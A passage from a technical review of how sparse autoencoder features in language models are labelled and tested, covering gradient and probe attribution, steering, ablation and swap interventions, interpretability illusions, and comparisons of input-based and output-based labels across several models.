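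The general proof works the same way. Guo and colleagues consider the span of the differences between observed activation vectors. If an edit's average lies partly outside this span, they can add a term to the output function that is zero on all the data but changes the edit's effect by any amount. The conclusion holds only if such altered functions count as possible. Someone with good reason to rule them out, based on how the model works, could learn more from the same data.

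In their own test data, they compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and the median steering edit was more than 99.9% outside the observed directions. But no group had more than eleven prompts, while the activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries at each token, so this is weak evidence about what a much larger collection would contain. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ sometimes differed on natural text, enough data could in principle distinguish the two models.

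More data would not make a simple correlation a reliable estimate of a feature's effect, however. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ had a correlation of 0.99 and the output were equal to $h_2$, then $h_1$ would have a correlation of 0.99 with the output, but editing $h_1$ would not change the output.

### Three ways a probe can go wrong

A correlation doesn't say how much the output should change after an edit. To get a prediction that they could compare with the gradient, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which here means a straight line relating the output to how far the activations point along a feature's direction. The probe's slope multiplied by the average edit gives a predicted change, $\rho$. They show that the difference between this and the gradient attribution is always the sum of three terms:

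$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}.$$

Each term can be seen alone in a small example.

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The probe's slope across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. | $h$ is −1 or 1, the output is $h^3$, and the edit adds 1. | 1 | 3 |
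| Omitted-variable term | Activations that vary together in the data do not move together in the edit. | $h_1 = h_2$, the output is $h_2$, and the edit adds 1 to $h_1$. | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | The edit is larger on prompts where the model is more (or less) sensitive to it. | $h$ is 0 or 2, the output is $h^2/4$, and the edit sets $h$ to 0. | −0.5 | −1 |

The last term is zero for steering, because steering makes the same edit on every prompt. It can be important for ablation, because ablating a feature that is inactive on most prompts makes a large edit on a few prompts and none on the rest.

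The gap measures how far the probe's prediction is from the gradient's, but the gradient's prediction can itself be wrong. In the last example, setting $h$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the others. The real average change is −0.5, as the probe predicts. The gradient gives −1 because it extends the steep slope at $h = 2$ down to $h = 0$, although the curve flattens out. Guo and colleagues therefore also had to compare both predictions with the effects of actual interventions.

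### Results on four models

They tested one SAE on each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output they measured was the log-probability of the correct answer. To find candidate features, they used FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much their activations help predict the output, while accounting for correlations between features.

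For the features it selected, the median gradient attribution was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. When the researchers instead steered very slightly with the features that had the steepest probe slopes, those slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the real effect, while the gradient was almost exactly right. Calculus gives reason to expect this, since steps this small typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

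The gradient had the right sign for about 95% or more of the FDFI features even when each was pushed by as much as its maximum activation. At five times that distance, its estimate was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of them. The gradient therefore gives poor estimates for the strongest steering experiments, which push features far beyond their normal range.

Ablating single features gave the following results. The correlations are averages over tasks between predicted and actual effects.

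| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe gets the sign right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, because it reads only the last token of the prompt. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong sign. The low figures therefore reflect the choice of token as much as the value of activation evidence in general. In a later check, they averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, which almost removed this problem. The sign predicted by the new probes still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features, and the predicted effects were typically several times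 too large.

On the two Gemma models, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of a feature's effect, but the correlation of about 0.6 leaves considerable uncertainty about the effect's size.

A highly ranked feature can affect the output less than a lower-ranked one. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first for this task changes the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that edit is only a quarter as large. On the scale the researchers used, the gradient-based estimates of the two changes were 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

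They chose this example after seeing their overall results, by a rule that required a task on which gradient-based selection had done better, so it is an illustration rather than a fair sample. In another example, a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, they ablated ten features at once, chosen by FDFI in one case and by gradients in the other. The summed gradient estimates predicted that the probability of "Italian" would rise in both cases, but it fell. Estimates that work for single features may fail when the edits are combined.

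Sets of features chosen by gradients had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by FDFI, which also relies on activations and outputs, was less clear than the proof might suggest. The gradient-chosen sets did better in 23 of the 28 combinations, but they did worse on average on Gemma 2 2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks. Careful use of activation data can therefore still find features with large effects, even though such data don't establish what a feature does.

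### From discovery scores to label scores

Guo and colleagues studied scores that researchers use to find features, but their argument also applies to scores for labels, and it is simpler for most of them. Input scores don't depend on a feature's decoder direction or on the later layers. Someone could retrain those layers so that a feature labelled "years" promotes the names of flowers, and its input scores on the same texts would not change.

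This result is stronger than the one for discovery scores. Discovery scores use the model's outputs, so an alternative model must give the same outputs on all the observed prompts, and the argument works only for edits that go outside the observed variation. An input score for a label uses no outputs, so changing the later layers would not change it. The score alone therefore does not determine the effect of any edit to the feature.

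The argument does not apply to claims about what a feature detects, because the later layers cannot make those claims false. It also shows only what is possible, not what is common. The later layers of a real model are not an arbitrary function, because they were trained together with the earlier ones. Training may well produce many features that both respond to a concept and promote it, like the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found. In that case, a high input score would be some evidence about a feature's effect, but we would need to measure both for many features to learn how good that evidence is.

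Someone with the model's weights can still work out a feature's effect by computing the gradient or running the intervention, even though the label scores alone are not enough. The argument does not apply to scores that already include such evidence, for example scores based on whether a label predicts what happens when a researcher amplifies the feature.

Knowing a feature's effect on one output isn't enough to label it. On the Turkish prompt, the gradient estimated the effect of ablating the feature ranked 23rd to within about a tenth of the true value, but the feature could still represent Turkey, languages in general or doubt about the answer. To choose between these labels, a researcher would have to measure the feature's effect on other outputs for which they make different predictions, such as the probability of "Arabic" after a question about Lebanon. Ablating the feature on the Lebanon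 prompt raised that probability from 0.448 to 0.462, which counts against a label that mentions only Turkey.

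## Testing a label by intervention

Gradients and logit projections estimate what a change to a feature would do. In an intervention, a researcher makes the change while the model runs and measures how the output changes. Interventions give the most direct evidence about a feature's effects, but they can mislead because the edit may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

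Each of the three common edits adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to the model's activations. The edits differ only in how the researcher chooses the multiple. In the table, $z_i$ is the feature's activation on the prompt, and $z_i^{\text{other}}$ is its activation on a second prompt.

| Edit | What it adds | Claim it can test | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
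| Steering | $\alpha d_i$, for a chosen strength $\alpha$ | Amplifying the feature moves the output towards the label's concept. | Whether the model uses the feature at its normal strength |
| Ablation | $-z_i d_i$, or the amount that brings the feature to its average | The model needs the feature for tasks that involve the concept. | Whether the feature carries this concept or something else the task needs |
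| Swap | $(z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i)\,d_i$ | The model reads the concept's value from the feature. | Whether the new answer came about by the model's usual route |

Swapping a feature's value lets a researcher test the most specific prediction. When the researcher gives a "years" feature its value from the prompt about 2000, only the answer 2001 counts as a success. Ablating a feature can make the model worse at a task for many reasons unrelated to the label. Ablation also has no effect on prompts where the feature is inactive, so the researcher needs prompts that activate it.

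### Keeping the reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly. If $h$ is the original vector, $D$ the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions and $b$ the decoder's constant term, the reconstruction leaves out an error

$$e = h - (b + Dz).$$

Suppose a researcher changes the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$ and replaces $h$ with the new reconstruction, $b + Dz'$. She has then made two changes at once, because she has also deleted $e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edit that avoids this by adding the error back:

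$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 60%, and the probability falls to 35% when researchers ablate a "years" feature by replacing the whole vector with an edited reconstruction. If the reconstruction lowers the probability to 37% even with every feature unchanged, nearly all of the drop comes from the missing reconstruction error rather than from ablating the feature. With the second formula, a null edit ($z' = z$) returns the original vector, so any change in the output comes from the change to the feature.

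The error may also contain information about the concept, so a small effect after this kind of ablation doesn't prove that the model can do without the concept. Keeping the error also doesn't guarantee that the edited vector resembles any the model produces naturally.

### The 2023 swap test on GPT-2

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used swaps to test GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In its example, the model is given the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year, and a neuron's value is replaced with its value from a prompt about another year. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the other prompt's answer after the swap. The model should solve the task perfectly without swaps, so that its own mistakes don't affect the measure.

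The experiment itself covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that account for about 80,000 of the labels. For numbers, the model had to convert miles to kilometres or compare two years. For locations, it had to name a country's capital. Because they had found no task on which changing one neuron was enough, the researchers swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of the candidates to all of them, and chose each group in three ways:

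- by how confident GPT-4's method was that the concept explained the neuron;
- by how well the neuron's activations on the test prompts singled out the relevant tokens;
- at random.

On most tasks, editing the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out worked about as well as editing random ones. Labels about numbers did better, but still far worse than ranking the neurons by their activations.

The best ranking also came from inputs, although this result is often taken as a failure of input evidence. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the target tokens accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The neurons' activations therefore carried information about which neurons mattered, and GPT-4's labels had lost most of it. The comparison favours the activation ranking, which used the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 had seen only general text. As with the input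 test of the same labels, the result may not apply to SAE features.

### Scoring a label by the text the model writes

A swap needs a task with a known answer, and few labels come with one. Paulo and colleagues devised a score that works for any label. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A second model, the scorer, then reads each continuation and computes how probable the label is as a description. If $\ell$ is the label, $t$ the normal text and $t'$ the text written under the intervention, the score is

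$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{t'}\big[\log p(\ell \mid t')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log p(\ell \mid t)\big]\Big],$$

averaged over prompts $x$. A score of 3 (in natural logarithms) means that the label is typically about 20 times as probable after the edited text. A score of zero means that the edit did nothing to make the label more apt.

It would be easy to get a high score by brute force. Turn a feature up far enough and the model may write "reputation" over and over, which makes the label "words about reputation" very probable but shows little about what the feature does at lower strengths. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at the same strength, which they define by how far the edit moves the model's predictions. If $q(v \mid x)$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $q'(v \mid x)$ its probability after the edit, the strength is the average KL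 divergence

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_v q(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{q(v \mid x)}{q'(v \mid x)}\right].$$

An edit's strength is zero if it doesn't change the model's output. If the model was evenly split between two tokens, an edit that makes the split 90 to 10 has a strength of 0.51, and one that makes it 99 to 1 has a strength of 1.61. The same multiple of two decoder directions can change the output by very different amounts, so fixing the multiple would not make the comparison fair.

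They tested features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with labels written from the features' effects. Trained features scored higher than features from an untrained SAE, and correct labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The second control is especially useful because an edit that only garbled the text would help a random label about as much as the correct one. A label can still score well when the steered text is bad. If a steered model repeats a few phrases about introspection, a scorer will rate "introspection" as a very good description. Fixing the KL divergence limits how far the predictions move but doesn't ensure that the text is coherent.

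### One feature at several strengths

People often check an SAE feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical strength and seeing whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this tests only one cell of a grid. The columns are steering strengths, both negative and positive. The rows are different edits: one feature, several features together, or a random direction of matched size.

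Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most strongly typically opened with a denial of having thoughts or emotions. They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", repeating each question 12 times at every intervention strength.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
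|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers much rarer, whereas a feature that simply promoted them should have kept their rate high. At +500, the model adopted a contemplative voice. When asked whether it was sentient, it wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Contemplative words rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100. The label fairly describes when the feature is active, but it is wrong about the effect of steering.

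The second voice was often not very coherent. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The rest tended to repeat lines about pondering the nature of thought. The push was also large, at about a third of the average length of the activation vectors on the prompts and more than half on the words the model generated. The contemplative voice may therefore appear only at strengths the feature never reaches when the model runs normally. If so, it would count against a label for what steering does, but not against a claim about how the model uses the feature.

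A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Its label combined AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Steering the feature at a strength of −200 cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed as varied, and 89% of the answers passed the coherence check.

Other features show why the shape of the curve isn't enough. One Qwen feature, labeled as being about humans creating art, behaved almost as a steering label would predict. Philosophical vocabulary appeared in 50% of answers without steering, 0% at −1000 and 99% at +500. Another feature, labeled "metaphysical questions", seemed to reverse its effect at +1000, where philosophical vocabulary nearly disappeared, but 89% of the answers at that setting were loops or nonsense.

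Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features and found no further coherent switch. They attribute this to the model, whose text is already repetitive at the strengths that change its style, so the study can't show how often labels fail in this way. They also based their labels on the models' answers to their own prompts. A broader collection of texts might have revealed the feature's contemplative side from the start.

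Testing a feature at a single strength can mislead, so a better test uses a range of strengths in both directions and examines the output at each. Strengths within the feature's natural range give the best evidence of what it normally does. Some patching experiments go far beyond that range, multiplying feature values by up to 15, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

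### Roles that a single ablation can hide

An ablation may have no effect even if the model relies on the feature. The model may carry the same information elsewhere, or later components that are usually inactive may compensate once the feature is gone. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an SAE can split one concept across several features, so removing only one understates their shared role.

The natural control is to edit features that are likely to substitute for each other at the same time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with three features from Qwen: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind, and one for wonder and the cosmos. The three affected a similar range of topics, although their decoder directions were nearly at right angles. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of −500 left unrelated tasks intact. When they suppressed all three, the model kept the layout of a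 recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+", and its explanation of a car engine became repetitive text about high pressure.

They conclude that the features can replace one another, but that the model needs at least some of them to write meaningful content. To check whether these three were special, they suppressed five other trios of the same combined size. None of the 360 completions contained the codes, though suppressing the other trios also did damage and produced more loops than suppressing the original trio.

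The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. These features stood out because they were more active in introspective answers than in recipes, so a strength of −500 probably pushed them far below zero instead of just removing their activity. The result shows what happens when the activations move in an unusual direction. Setting all three features to zero would test more directly whether the model's recipe writing depends on them.

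The joint edit also added three directions together, so at the same strength it was nearly twice as large as each single edit. For a fair comparison, the joint and single edits have to be the same total size.

### Damage that looks like an effect

Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so a change in the output doesn't by itself show that the feature's direction matters. For comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 random directions and chose a strength at which they distorted the activations about as much as the joint edit did. The random directions, the joint edit, and the philosophy feature alone at −1000 all lengthened the activation vectors by 50% to 58% and turned them by about the same angle.

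| Edit | Completions with placeholder codes | Variety of vocabulary, relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.65 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.65 |

Random directions did a lot of damage (last column), but of a different kind, since the model usually still wrote a recognisable recipe with real ingredients. On the recipe prompt alone, the codes appeared in 4 of 12 completions under the joint edit and in 2 of 400 under random directions, so the size of the push doesn't explain them.

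The comparison is biased toward the joint edit, because the detector looks for the kind of codes that edit produced and would miss any distinctive damage caused by a random direction. The gap between the joint edit and the single feature is also not firmly established, since the uncertainty intervals of the two rates overlap slightly. Only seven completions support the joint edit's rate, and four of those came from one prompt.

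Results on two other models support the contrast with random directions. In Gemma, turning up three features together broke 58% of unrelated answers, while random directions of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features together broke 21% of unrelated answers, while random directions broke none. But in Llama, pushing a single feature equally hard broke 12.5% and narrowed the vocabulary as much as the joint edit did. In that case, the joint edit may have done more damage than the weaker single-feature edit just because it was larger.

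Automated checks can easily miss the damage steering does. The usual detectors, which look for very short answers or the same word many times in a row, flagged nothing in sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Another common check, which measures how probable the text is under the unsteered model, can mislead because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well, while a real change of style scores poorly. Measuring the variety of the vocabulary catches much of what these checks miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not have human raters confirm their thresholds.

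### Success by an unusual route

An edit can also produce the expected effect in fluent text for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the model's natural distribution. This can happen even if every feature stays within its normal range. If two features always rise together, changing only one creates a combination the later layers have never received. The departure is harmless if it has no effect on those layers, but it is a problem if it triggers a computation that the model doesn't otherwise perform.

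*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a swap can create such a route. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example of the mechanism. Suppose that a model's activations are three numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and that its output is $h_2 + h_3$. On prompt A the activations are $(2, 0, 1)$, so the output is 1, and on prompt B they are $(0, 0, 0)$, so the output is 0.

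- The first number differs between the prompts, but nothing downstream reads it. It is disconnected.
- The second can change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. It is dormant.
- The third is the one that naturally makes the outputs differ.

Now swap the activation along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from A into B. The two prompts differ along $v$ by $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$:

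$$(0, 0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0), \qquad \text{output} = 1 + 0 = 1.$$

The model now gives A's answer, although the third number, which it normally uses, hasn't changed. The edit used the disconnected number's value to change the dormant number, which makes the swap look like a complete success.

Testing the two parts separately shows the problem. Swapping only the first number gives $(2, 0, 0)$, and the output stays at 0. Swapping only the second changes nothing, because it is zero on both prompts. If the direction really carried the information, swapping at least one of its parts should have had some effect.

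Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model. The model had to supply the right name to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swaps along it change the answer. In one MLP layer, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to this illusion because they have many disconnected directions, which are patterns of neuron activity that don't affect the layer's output. DAS also found a direction that further experiments confirmed as genuine, so it doesn't always produce the illusion. Other researchers have disputed both Makelov and colleagues' interpretation and how common such cases are.

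An SAE feature should be less likely than a direction learned by DAS to change the answer through a dormant route. DAS is trained to find any direction that changes the answer, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct natural activations, and a component that never varies doesn't help with that. Steering SAE features could still activate a dormant route if the steering is strong, or if the features were the few picked from thousands because they change the answer most.

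Another check is to copy the entire activation vector from the second prompt and compare its effect with that of the direction alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if a vector is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. So if one direction produces 110% of the whole vector's effect, the rest of the vector must push the output back by about 10%. On one benchmark, directions learned by DAS typically had two to three times the effect of the whole vector. They trace most of this excess to training that rewards a larger effect, and most of it disappears when the training aims to match the effect of the natural change instead. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates the concept better. The check would miss the misleading direction in the three-number example,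 because that direction and the whole vector both change the output by exactly 1.

### How often do wrong routes occur?

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits worked through an unusual route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and to choose "he" or "she". The hidden routes were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen could then tell whether a successful edit had depended on the routes by switching them off.

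Keeping edited activations close to natural ones does not guarantee that an edit works through a natural mechanism. In the pronoun task, edits that succeeded by the wrong route tended to be closer to natural activations. Using distance to detect them was therefore worse than guessing, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46 for the two standard distance measures, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden route lets a small, ordinary-looking change in the activations change the decision.

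This also applies to newer methods that keep steering within the natural range. Ordinary steering moves the activations in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that instead follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie. If the activations for the months of the year formed a circle, for instance, a straight path from January to July would cross the empty middle, while this method would follow the circle. Staying on the surface removes one source of strange states, but a researcher would still have to check what happens in the later layers.

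Liu and Chen rerun the edited model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. When the planted routes drove individual neurons outside their usual range, this test identified the routes well, with an AUC of 0.82 or more. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in most settings, though on one model and task no method was reliably better than chance.

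In the original models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. Some of these edits resembled steering, with pushes of up to five times the natural difference between two classes. This suggests that the most visible kind of wrong route is rare, at least for simple grammatical choices. It is weak evidence about unusual combinations, since the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind. The one worrying result came from Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen ran DAS after ruling out the direction it would normally find and the main directions of variation. When they excluded only one or four of those main directions, about 30% of the successful edits on "is" and "are" showed signs of an unusual route.

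### Predicting side effects

An edit that has the intended effect may also change things it shouldn't. Checking every feature for such side effects would take a large number of steering experiments. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether measurements made before steering could predict which features can be steered with few side effects.

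For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the decoder direction at the last token of many texts and recorded two properties. Stability is how consistently the edit changes the logits in the same direction from one text to another. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the logits on text $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average change, one version of the measure is

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|.$$

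Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. Duan added the same amount to the feature everywhere instead of fixing it at one value, because a fixed value would raise the feature on some texts and lower it on others.

The predictors included how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how large its logit projection is. Together they predicted how many later features would be disturbed, with rank correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature's activation frequency or typical activation strength alone predicted side effects less well. The most useful single predictor differed between models, so a rule of thumb from one may not work in another.

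Duan then used the predictions to choose features and steered with them on new texts. In GPT-2, the features expected to behave well were more stable than those expected to behave badly (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama, they had less collateral spread (0.21 against 0.28) but were not reliably more stable. In Pythia, they were clearly better only on stability, and in Gemma only on collateral spread, by a small margin. Each group had only 25 to 32 features. Most experiments used a single, modest steering strength, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral spread weakened when Duan doubled the strength.

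Such a screen could save a researcher from testing many poor candidates for steering, but it doesn't test their labels. The feature that responds to business competition and promotes "war" could be stable, and the label "business competition" would still be a bad guide to steering with it. Collateral spread can also penalize a feature for its normal function. A "grammatical subject" feature that works by changing later features would get a high score because it would disturb many of them while barely moving the logits.

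## How often input and output evidence disagree

Published comparisons of input and output evidence range from fair agreement to a slight negative correlation. The results vary partly because the researchers compared different things. Some tested the same label against both a feature's inputs and its effects on outputs, while others wrote two labels for the same feature, compared different features, or compared whole autoencoders. Only testing one label both ways can show directly that it fits a feature's inputs but not its effects.

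### One label, two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for about 12,000 features in four language models. They compared labels that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of evidence. The first was texts that activate the feature, though for SAE features they took these labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The second, projected tokens, was the 50 tokens at each end of the feature's logit projection. The third, token changes, was the tokens whose logits rose or fell most when the researchers held the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts.

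They then ran every label through the same two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's peak activation was higher, on average, in the first five. When the label for an SAE feature is bad, the feature often activates on neither group, and a tie counts as a failure, so a guessed label passes much less than half of the time.

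In the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature held at four different values. It did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first, for three groups of SAE features. The margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

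| Evidence behind the label | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers | GPT-2 small, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Projected tokens | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token changes | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, one new label | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three labels joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

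Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that, in their main results, which cover other groups of features, labels from activating texts did better on the input test and the other labels did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 points. For the groups in the table, the input advantage is clear, but the output differences are small. In GPT-2's residual stream, the output difference is negligible. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for projected tokens and 54.9% for token changes.

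A useless label still passes the output test a third of the time, so these pass rates overstate how often labels help. If the judge guesses whenever a label gives it no clue, a pass rate of 49.2% means that only about 24% of the labels helped, and a rate of 56.5% means that about 35% did. Most labels therefore didn't help the judge identify the steered text, whether they were written from activating texts or from the feature's effects. Relying on input evidence can't be the only cause. Some features may have no effect that words describe well, and others may need stronger steering to show one.

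The test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. They produced half of the texts by holding the feature at negative values, which suppresses it, and a label for what the feature promotes may not fit those texts. They also used only three prompts, which is a small sample if steering depends on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering does vary with the prompt and sometimes goes against the intended direction.

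Each kind of label also has an advantage on the test that resembles its source. For example, token-change labels come from holding a feature at a high value, and the output test uses the same method. But six graduate students who rated labels for 100 features also preferred labels from activating texts as descriptions of inputs and labels from projected tokens as descriptions of effects, although the second preference was weaker than expected from the automated test.

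Labels that combine the evidence did best overall. In Gemma they beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points on each test. A new label written from all the raw evidence usually did better on inputs, while a label made by joining the three finished labels did better on outputs. The joined label contains the label from activating texts word for word, yet on Llama it passed the input test 17 points less often than that label alone. Gemini probably wrote some of its five sentences about the feature's effects, and those sentences did not activate the feature, so a true statement about outputs can lower a label's input score.

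### Two labels for one feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared pairs of labels by hand for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. One label in each pair came from activating texts and the other from projected tokens.

- In 41% of pairs, the two labels were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that fit together, as with the feature that is active on political events and promotes words for days and months.
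- In another 23%, the tokens suggested a broader concept than the texts did.
- In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One feature's texts suggested notable places, organisations and events, while its tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose.

The researchers included only labels that had passed both tests, so the sample leaves out features whose labels failed, and none of the 59% of pairs that differed contains a failed label. The unrelated pairs also suggest that the tests are lenient. Both labels can pass the output test if one is right and the judge makes a lucky guess on the other, and the input test requires only that the label's sentences activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do.

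Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for faulty labels directly. They checked the first 50 features of an SAE in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using labels from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. They wanted each label to be short and clear, to cover most of the feature's activations and to mention any obvious effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
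| Described inputs when the feature seemed to be about predicting the next token | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

Seven out of 50 is 14%, but with so few features the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. The seven labels are incomplete rather than false if their author meant them only as detection claims.

A researcher examined one of those features by hand and wrote that it predicts a next token related to applications. That label would help someone steer with the feature, but it scored only 55% on detection, while Delphi's label for the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. Like the label about female pronouns, the hand-written label is hard for a scorer to use because it describes what the model predicts next.

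Across 27 features, labels by human experts averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi. Effects on outputs were only part of the reason. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of careful labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an AI agent that could steer features while it investigated them. The agent rarely steered, because what it learned from steering did not raise its detection and fuzzing scores. Other automatic labellers trained or selected on input scores will probably make little use of steering too.

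Output evidence can sometimes help where input evidence is missing. Neuronpedia lists some features as dead, meaning that no text in its sample activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and built 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens it promotes or suppresses. In the residual stream, 62% of these features activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9% in MLP layers.

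The tokens contributed more to that success than the labels did. For 73% of the revived features, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough. Sentences that Gemini wrote from the labels revived only 70 features, or about 4% of the sample. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some successes may be luck, and trying the same number of random tokens would show how many. Still, a feature that looks meaningless because a sample of text never activates it may have both an input pattern and an effect.

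### Features that are easier to describe from one side

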